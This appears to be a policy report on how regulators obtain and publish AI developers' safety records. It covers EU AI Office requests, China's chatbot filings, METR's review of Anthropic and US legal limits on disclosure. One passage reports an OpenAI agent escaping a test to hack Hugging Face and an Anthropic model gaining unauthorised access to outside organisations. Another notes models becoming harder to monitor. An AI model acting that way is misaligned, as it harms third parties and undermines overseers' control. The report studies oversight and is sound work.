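Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of their key decisions about risk, but they can wait to compile this information until the AI Office asks for it. Waiting saves work, but it makes it easier to present those decisions as more orderly than they were.

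The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish one for a model that meets the Code's test for being at least as safe as an earlier model.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. For the first year it relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, meetings in which it questions developers about their safety practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the office's first choice even now, before it turns to its formal powers.

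The office used those powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

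The Commission's questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Not every developer had to answer questions about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the developers it questioned.

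The office faced two harder cases that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

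In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies. The office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This illustrates why a power to demand records matters even when companies cooperate.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. The obstacle may be its definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. If a company could rely on that exclusion whenever a model escaped from a test, the AI Office would have little power over some of the most alarming failures.

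By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter that month from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted officials to check companies' claims about compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare.

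The AI Office appears to have used only the mildest of its formal powers so far, and it has announced no fines under these rules. Four months is too short to call that a failure, but staffing is a more serious worry. Agence Europe reports that the office has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety. The FDA office that reviews new drugs had more than 1,000. The AI Office has far fewer products to examine, but its 40 safety staff could not read many complete sets of test transcripts.

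The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the EU adopted in 2026, left the documentation duties and request powers for general-purpose models in place. It postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. As proposed, the package made the AI Office the sole supervisor of products whose maker also built the underlying model, which would give the same small staff more to do.

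### China reviews chatbots before launch

China's filing system grew out of its controls on online content. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Within ten working days of launching a service, they must describe the algorithm, explain where they use it and submit their own assessment of its security. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment studied the filing system's user manual in 2022 and found that companies are also asked which data sets they used for training.

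The rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, are stricter in practice. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually files with the provincial branch of the CAC, which checks the documents and passes them to the national office. The service can't launch until it clears this review. If the product is built on a model that has already cleared the review, a simpler registration with the local branch is usually enough.

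The company submits a form about the model and its training data, a security assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff followed when labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A 2024 technical standard specifies much of the assessment. For example, staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The company must also have at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.

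The standard gives Chinese officials a common test with a pass mark, which neither the EU nor the American states have. But the test mainly covers what a chatbot writes, especially about politics, so a model could pass it easily and still be very good at hacking.

Chinese officials also test the models directly. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that they were putting large batches of questions to models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its first application had failed for unclear reasons, so staff asked other companies what to change. The process took months. The FDA, by contrast, tells applicants why it rejected them.

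After a service launches, the Cyberspace Administration of China can inspect it and make the company explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Fines under the 2022 algorithm rules are at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), so companies probably worry much more about having a service suspended.

The public learns almost nothing from these files. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing. The CAC's list gives little more than each model's name, the company, its location and the date. The older register of algorithms is slightly more informative because it includes the company's short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. Neither includes the security assessments or the test results.

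### How the files compare with a drug dossier

| | FDA drug application | EU rules and Code of Practice | China's generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Data on individual patients | At least five examples from each relevant test, and more on request | Test questions, labelling rules and blocked keywords |
| First contact | Before the first human trial | Notice during development that a model with systemic risk is coming | Before public launch |
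| Can the company launch during the review? | No | Yes | No |
| What the public sees | The FDA's reviews, the label and trial results | A summary of the training data and sometimes an edited model report | A name and a few basic facts |

The AI Office could come closest to the FDA in its access to raw records, because it can request them and then run its own tests. But the FDA receives patient data with every application, while the AI Office has to request most records case by case, and a reviewer who doesn't already suspect a problem may never ask. Chinese officials can also run their own tests, but the documents they routinely receive are mostly the company's rules and self-assessment.

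Regulators in both systems publish far less than the American and European drug agencies do. Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to publish its assessment of a model, so outsiders can't tell whether the office found a model report convincing or even read it.

Rules in both the EU and China leave a gap for models used only inside a company. China's generative AI rules exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building a model with systemic risk, but the model report is due only at release. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers might never have to file a report. California and New York, by contrast, require large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from models used internally.

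## Can a regulator trust and use what AI companies submit?

A company can mislead a regulator by saying something false, by reporting only its best test results, by leaving unfavorable findings out of a summary, or by ensuring that nobody writes them down. California, New York and the EU can fine a company for false or misleading statements. The other methods are harder to police because everything the company submits may be true.

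### Picking the best of several test runs

An AI model can pass a test once and fail it the next time, because its software normally chooses each word partly at random. Suppose a model fails a safety test half the time, and its developer runs the test five times and may choose which run to report. The chance that all five runs fail is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so the developer will have a passing run to report about 97% of the time. A regulator who sees only that run learns almost nothing.

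The chance of having at least one pass to report rises quickly with the number of runs, even for a very unsafe model:

| Runs to choose from | Model fails 50% of runs | Model fails 80% | Model fails 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 97% | 67% | 23% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 64% |

An AI developer could realistically run a test 20 times, since it can often repeat one overnight. A drug company can't afford to repeat a phase 3 trial that many times.

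When developers test a model, they choose the prompts, the tools it can use and the number of attempts it gets. A company would like a low score on a test for a dangerous ability, and it can get one by testing the model badly. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, a test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Staff can also skew results without meaning to deceive anyone, by searching for bugs in the test only when a result looks alarming.

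A test plan that the developer files in advance removes most of this freedom. The plan would specify the model version, the questions, the tools, the number of runs and the pass mark. If the pass mark were 16 out of 20 runs, the model that fails half the time would meet it less than 1% of the time. A safer model that fails 5% of runs would meet it more than 99% of the time.

But because AI tests cost little to run, a developer could try a test privately, find a version of the model that passes, and only then file the plan. Drug companies have much less opportunity to do this, since they need the FDA's permission before they test a drug on people. An AI regulator would therefore also want a complete log of every run, recorded automatically by the testing software. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to discard a run, such as a crash, but the log would still keep the run and the reason, just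 as laboratory rules for drugs require the original entry to stay readable after a correction.

The company could also make the log hard to alter later. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from the contents of any file, and changing the file changes the code. If each log entry includes the hash of the one before, nobody can delete an old entry without changing every later hash. The company could send the latest hash to the regulator each week, which would let the regulator check in a later inspection that earlier entries hadn't changed, without revealing their contents in the meantime. This wouldn't catch a run that staff never logged. The ledger of computing jobs that Dean and Larsen propose might, though a single test may use too little compute for anyone to notice.

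### Records that nobody writes

A duty to disclose gives staff a reason to write less. The tobacco lawyers who worried about "deadwood" are an old example, and Google, which also develops leading AI models, is a recent one. In his 2024 antitrust ruling against the company, Judge Amit Mehta described the lengths to which it went "to avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants". For years, Google deleted many employees' chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them, and it trained staff to avoid certain words about competition. The case concerned its search business, but the same habits in a safety team would keep the doubts and disagreements that a regulator most needs to see out of the records.

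AI companies have to keep some records. Engineers need training logs to do their jobs, and companies store AI agents' transcripts to monitor the agents. But a demand for every internal message about risk would probably result in fewer of the records that people write, such as objections to releasing a model.

A regulator would do better to require a few specific documents, including the test log and a signed memo that explains each release and records any objections from safety staff. A missing memo would then be a violation, and the regulator would not have to prove that the company had deleted it. The law could also adopt the rule from drug regulation that a report is not an admission of harm. Staff might still write a bland memo and have the real argument in a meeting, so investigators would have to interview people as well as read files.

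### Anthropic's public and private estimates

A summary can also mislead by leaving out how uncertain its author is. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report on the risks of its models that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, the nonprofit that read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

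Anthropic's safety framework treats progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The small difference between 1.97 and two times that rate therefore matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public version of the report would have had little reason to ask whether it had.

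METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the survey was among several pieces of non-public evidence that Anthropic only summarised. Outsiders can't easily tell from a summary of the results that a survey was weak.

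### What METR saw at Anthropic and what it could publish

METR then carried out the deepest outside examination of an AI developer's research records so far. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own list of the data, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of released models for the work.

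Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clearly defined goal. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range is their judgement, not a statistical result, though Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval.

The main publishable evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa points out that other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4.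 The published numbers alone are therefore consistent with either almost no acceleration or nearly triple the earlier rate.

METR had better evidence for its estimate but reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

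Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. But METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know where information is missing.

Outsiders can still check whether published estimates are consistent with each other. Cotra reasons that if AI doubles the overall rate of progress while the growth of compute stays the same, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the speedup in algorithms. Good ideas also get harder to find, so she settles on about ten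 times. Anthropic's staff estimated on average that their best internal model made them 12 times faster. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because the staff estimate came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

Anthropic also controlled what METR examined. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capability research. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It disclosed all this itself, which is a good reason to trust its account, but a regulator with legal powers would not have had to accept these terms.

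### Inspectors, outside assessors, insiders and fines

In some ways an inspector would have an easier job at an AI company than at a drug trial. FDA inspectors can trace an average back to patients' charts, but they can't repeat the trial on the same patients. An AI inspector could pick a score from a model report, read the transcripts behind it and rerun the test on the saved version of the model. A hash would show whether that was the version the company had tested. Testing the model on new questions would also show whether it had merely memorized the old ones.

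The European Commission can obtain this kind of access, but California can't do so routinely. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an American advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement will have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also criticises the lack of mandatory audits and a dedicated regulator.

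The Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, from November 2026, is more favourable. Ziosi and 12 co-authors describe the law as a way to gather evidence while nobody yet knows which rules would work. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and, they say, gives the government power to verify companies' claims. That overstates what officials can do now, since they mostly receive summaries. The co-authors accept that California must expand its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list decisions the state still has to make, such as how much detail to expect in a framework and which incident reports to deal with first.

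Outside assessors can supply some of the missing checks, but their access varies widely. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research mainly from information the company provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

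Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators should see the information and share their conclusions. It also thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. These principles are sensible, but Anthropic chose the evaluators and can change the arrangement.

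*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California Governor Newsom had signed bills on independent AI audits by mid-September 2026. The governor's office calls them the first American standards for outside audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Common standards make audits easier to compare, but an auditor who meets them can still miss whatever the developer withholds.

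The Assure Act, or AB 1, a bill that went before California's legislature on 7 December 2026, would go much further. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so it would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales.

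State assignment would fix the most obvious weakness of METR's arrangement, because the company could no longer choose its assessor. Evaluators' ability to read any file and send it to the state unredacted would matter just as much. Evaluators might also grow too close to the people they work beside. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the inspectors it stations at power plants can stay at one site. Boeing's authorised representatives had a worse conflict, since the company they checked also paid them. The bill is only a proposal, and Newsweek notes that the draft federal law on AI could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

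Even a resident evaluator may not hear about a test that staff ran quietly and dropped, but the person who ran it knows. SB 53 protects some employees who come forward but doesn't pay them, unlike the law that rewarded Ranbaxy's whistleblower. Insiders at publicly traded companies may be able to seek a reward from the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. But they must show that the company broke securities law, and hiding a danger from a state office may not violate it.

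Fines can make lying less attractive, but California's are too small to do much. SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers works out at about $1.4 million a day, so the $1 million maximum fine is less than a day's revenue for any of them. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' worth. A fine deters lying only if the company expects to be caught, so the same fine deters more when there are inspectors.

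### Who would read the files?

Drug companies pay much of the cost of the FDA's review of their applications. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, and the FDA used the money to hire hundreds of staff. The new AI regulators have far fewer staff than the FDA.

| Regulator | Staff | Main source of money |
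|---|---|---|
| FDA office that reviews new drugs | More than 1,000 | Drug companies' fees |
| EU AI Office | 40 on AI safety | EU budget |
| New York's AI office | No number in the law | Charges on large frontier developers |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No number in the law, and AI is a small part of its work | State budget |

New York's method could fund a well-staffed regulator. If developers released 20 frontier models a year and paid the FDA's fee for each, the fees would total about $94 million, enough for a few hundred staff.

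One drawback of fees is that companies expect something in return. In exchange for the drug fees, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. New York's office has less reason to hurry, since a developer can release a model without waiting for the office.

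METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many people a regulator would need. Two and a half people spent 11 weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's work, on one main question at one company. At that rate, five experts could complete about eight such examinations a year. A small office could therefore investigate the few leading developers properly from time to time, but it could not review every model in depth.

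A regulator doesn't have to read everything a company submits. If 1% of a model's test transcripts contain a serious failure, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. This works only if the regulator draws the sample itself from a complete log. AI could help search the remaining transcripts, but the regulator shouldn't rely on the developer's own model to find the developer's mistakes.

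Hiring those five experts may be harder than paying for them, because governments and AI companies compete for the same few people. Since working on the Carnegie report, one co-author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. A state could make its evaluators wait a year or two before working for a company they had examined. That would protect their independence, but some of the best candidates would probably turn the job down.

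## How much of what is submitted can be made public?

Once a regulator has a company's records, it still has to decide who else may read them. Companies give three reasons for keeping them secret: competitors would profit from them, attackers would use them, and employees would stop writing honestly. These reasons apply to different records, and some weaken with time.

### Competitors, attackers and frank employees

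American law gives the most protection to information with commercial value. A trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training code and the exact mixture of training data fit this description well. The AI company xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The argument for secrecy is much weaker for safety test results. A competitor can't do much with the news that a model failed a test, and embarrassment alone doesn't make something a trade secret. Commercial value also fades, often within a year or two in AI.

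The security argument covers fewer records but is stronger for those it covers. Model weights, working instructions for a weapon and descriptions of unfixed flaws could help someone harm third parties. A software flaw stops being sensitive once the company fixes it, while a recipe for a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. Companies can apply this argument too broadly. The questions in a biology test may help an attacker, but the score, the number of attempts and the pass mark rarely will.

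Candour matters for records that people write, such as objections to a release or accounts of near misses. Tobacco scientists and Google employees wrote less, or kept less, because their companies feared hostile readers. Automatic test logs don't have this problem, because software records the same thing whoever reads it later. Delaying publication protects candour less than it protects commercial value, since employees decide what to write today by guessing who will read it in future. American air accident investigators are not allowed to publish cockpit recordings, but as a compromise they release a transcript of the relevant parts.

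The table gives a rough judgement of how strong each reason is for the main AI records.

| Record | Commercial value | Security | Candour | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training code | Strong | Strong | None | Nothing |
| Training data | Strong for the exact mixture, weak for broad sources | Weak | Weak | Sources and approximate sizes |
| Compute and loss figures | Moderate, but fading | Weak | Weak | Totals, perhaps after a delay |
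| Test methods and scores | Weak | Weak | Weak | Almost everything |
| Transcripts of weapons or hacking tests | Weak | Strong | Weak | A general description |
| Incident reports | Weak | Strong until the company fixes the problem | Moderate | A full account after the fix |
| Release memos and objections | Moderate | Weak | Strong | The decision and the main reasons |

### When publishing a secret counts as taking property

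The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental studies of its pesticides, and it had to submit the studies to the EPA before it could sell the products. The Court held that whether disclosing a study counted as a taking depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted it.

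Monsanto had no claim over studies it submitted before October 1972, because the law did not then guarantee secrecy. From then until the autumn of 1978, companies could mark material as a trade secret and the EPA had to keep it confidential, so publishing those studies would break a promise and could be a taking of property. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to publish safety data, though not manufacturing methods. Monsanto knew this when it submitted later studies, so it had no claim over those either. For the studies submitted between 1972 and 1978, the company could ask for money but could not stop the disclosure.

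A new AI statute should therefore announce its publication rules before companies submit anything. If developers know from the start that their test results will become public a year after release, they will find it hard to argue that they expected secrecy. Changing the rules later is riskier. If California's legislators decided to publish the confidential summaries of internal-use risks, they would be safer applying the change only to future summaries. Governor Newsom signed AB 2013, California's law on training data, in 2024, but it covers models released since January 2022. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that this retroactive reach could strengthen a takings claim.

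Monsanto also got permission to sell a pesticide in return for its data. Tobacco companies relied on this difference when they challenged a Massachusetts law that required them to list each brand's ingredients and let the state publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. The federal appeals court in Boston struck down the law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). According to the lead opinion, Massachusetts offered the companies nothing for their recipes except the chance to go on selling a legal product. The judges in the majority did not agree on all the reasoning, and the decision binds federal courts only in part of New England and Puerto Rico.

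The Massachusetts decision is a problem for the state AI laws, because they don't give developers a licence either. The Supreme Court added to the problem in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where it described Monsanto's permission to sell dangerous pesticides as a valuable government benefit but held that selling raisins was not. Nobody knows yet whether judges would treat selling an AI model as such a benefit. A careful legislature would publish test results, which have an obvious connection to safety, and keep the full details of how a model was built confidential.

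A more recent decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), favours the states. It comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Oregon. Oregon requires drug companies to report on large price increases and posts most of what they submit. It withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The court rejected the industry trade association's argument that any use of that exception would be a taking. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed with this part because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a similar exception, so no company could reasonably expect absolute secrecy there.

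The association has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. It asks, among other questions, whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can never have a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets are safe (SCOTUSblog, 2026). AI developers would have a better claim than drug companies under such a rule, since hardly anyone regulated them until recently. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its opinion (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

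### Why a public-records request will rarely work

The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from requests for federal records. For about 45 years, courts generally asked whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for individual stores' food stamp revenue. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is required.

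Under the old test, someone would have had to explain how news of a failed safety test could help an AI company's competitors. Now the company's habit of keeping such results private may be almost enough to justify withholding them. If Congress passes an AI law, most of the files will probably stay secret unless the law specifies which records the agency must publish. A clear instruction would also protect officials, because a federal employee who reveals a trade secret without legal authority commits a crime.

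*Argus Leader* applies only to the federal act. States have their own public-records laws, and California and New York have already exempted the most sensitive AI reports from theirs.

### What the government can make a company say

A duty to publish can also violate the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from having to speak as well as from censorship. Judges apply one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out:

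| Test | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The statement is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial public interest, and not unduly burdensome | Most disclosure laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary | Uncertain |
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Laws rarely survive |

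*Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* apply only to commercial speech, which usually means speech connected with selling something. The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that possibility.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that required certain pregnancy clinics to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice was factual, but the Court did not consider abortion an "uncontroversial" subject. Companies have since argued that scientific disagreement also makes a statement controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe mixed results. The Ninth Circuit upheld a notice about mobile phone radiation in 2019, but courts later struck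 down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods.

A law that made a developer announce that its model might escape human control would be vulnerable for the same reason, because experts disagree about that risk. Requiring the developer to report how often its model passed a named test would be much less vulnerable.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer parallel to the AI laws. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked these requirements because they made companies take positions on highly controversial political topics. But the judges suggested that a state could require a company to publish the moderation policies it already had.

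SB 53 partly fits that suggestion. Developers write their safety frameworks in their own words and then summarize the risk assessments they make under those frameworks. However, the law requires large developers to write a framework, and an assessment of catastrophic risk is partly an opinion. In another case, the Ninth Circuit objected to a law that made online businesses "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content. A developer could raise the same objection to SB 53's public reports. The basic facts in those reports, such as a model's release date and languages, would be hard to challenge.

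### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

AB 2013 is the first of these AI laws to reach an appeals court on free speech grounds. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 applies to companies of any size.

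xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short disclosure the next day. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The takings argument failed at this stage because xAI had not identified any particular secrets, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The company argued that differences between developers' datasets matter commercially, but did not allege that its own data or cleaning methods were unusual.

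The judge found the free speech argument harder. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between models. He was tempted to apply the *Zauderer* test, but chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements. He did not believe that the information would be useless to every consumer, but he accepted that later evidence might show that the summaries have little value or that California demands too much. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win.

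On appeal, xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. California's attorney general calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, usually defends speakers against the government, but it took California's side in this case. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about products.

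The court heard the appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The judges had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers still have to comply, and Bernal has paused the case in his court.

The appeal is formally only about whether to block the law temporarily. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad opinion for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief on California's side, expects the state to win. A ruling that the law was too vague, or that it took xAI's trade secrets, would probably damage other laws less. The Ninth Circuit's decisions also don't bind federal judges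 in New York or Illinois, although those judges would certainly read them.

The summaries matter less than the precedent. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing, and Popular AI describes OpenAI's as a list of broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. An illustrator could not use it to find out whether OpenAI had trained on a particular drawing. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers told the court that secret training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", which means that the test questions were in the model's training data. The researchers have a good case for disclosure, but a summary as general as OpenAI's would not reveal any of these problems.

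### Confidential reports are easier to defend

A state can more easily make a company report something to officials than make it tell the public. Part of the Appeal, a newsletter on appeals court decisions, explains that in the Ninth Circuit, after the Oregon drug case, a duty to report to the government faces strict scrutiny only if it compels a political or ideological statement. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a direct public disclosure rule, so he started from strict scrutiny and lowered the standard only because he found that the speech was commercial.

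The confidential summaries of internal-use risks that SB 53 requires would therefore probably survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than the public reports it requires. A duty to hand over an existing test log should survive more easily still, because nobody has to express an opinion or write anything new. This gives legislators a reason to ask for development records instead of written risk assessments.

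Sending a public statement through a government office doesn't remove the problem. In the *X Corp.* case, companies sent their reports to the attorney general, who had to publish them. In January 2026, Ninth Circuit judges considered a similar problem in a dispute over California's climate-risk law. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) describes them looking for a way to separate standardised facts from narratives that depend on a company's judgement. Under such a distinction, test scores and compute totals count as facts, but a memo about why a model is safe enough to release counts as a narrative.

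### Between full publication and a locked file

Legislators can choose a middle course between full publication and secrecy, and the right one depends on the record. Delayed publication works well for commercial secrets and for flaws that a company can fix. For example, a law could require loss figures to be published a year after a model's release. Developers replace models so quickly that readers would learn about a dangerous model too late to avoid it. They could still check whether the company's judgement had been sound, and the company would know in advance to expect that check.

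California's annual incident totals won't identify the models involved, as the news organisation CalMatters points out. Totals are useful when there are thousands of similar events, as with car crashes. With only a few large developers and perhaps a handful of incidents, readers may guess which company was responsible but still not learn what went wrong. Engineers would learn much more from a short description of each kind of failure.

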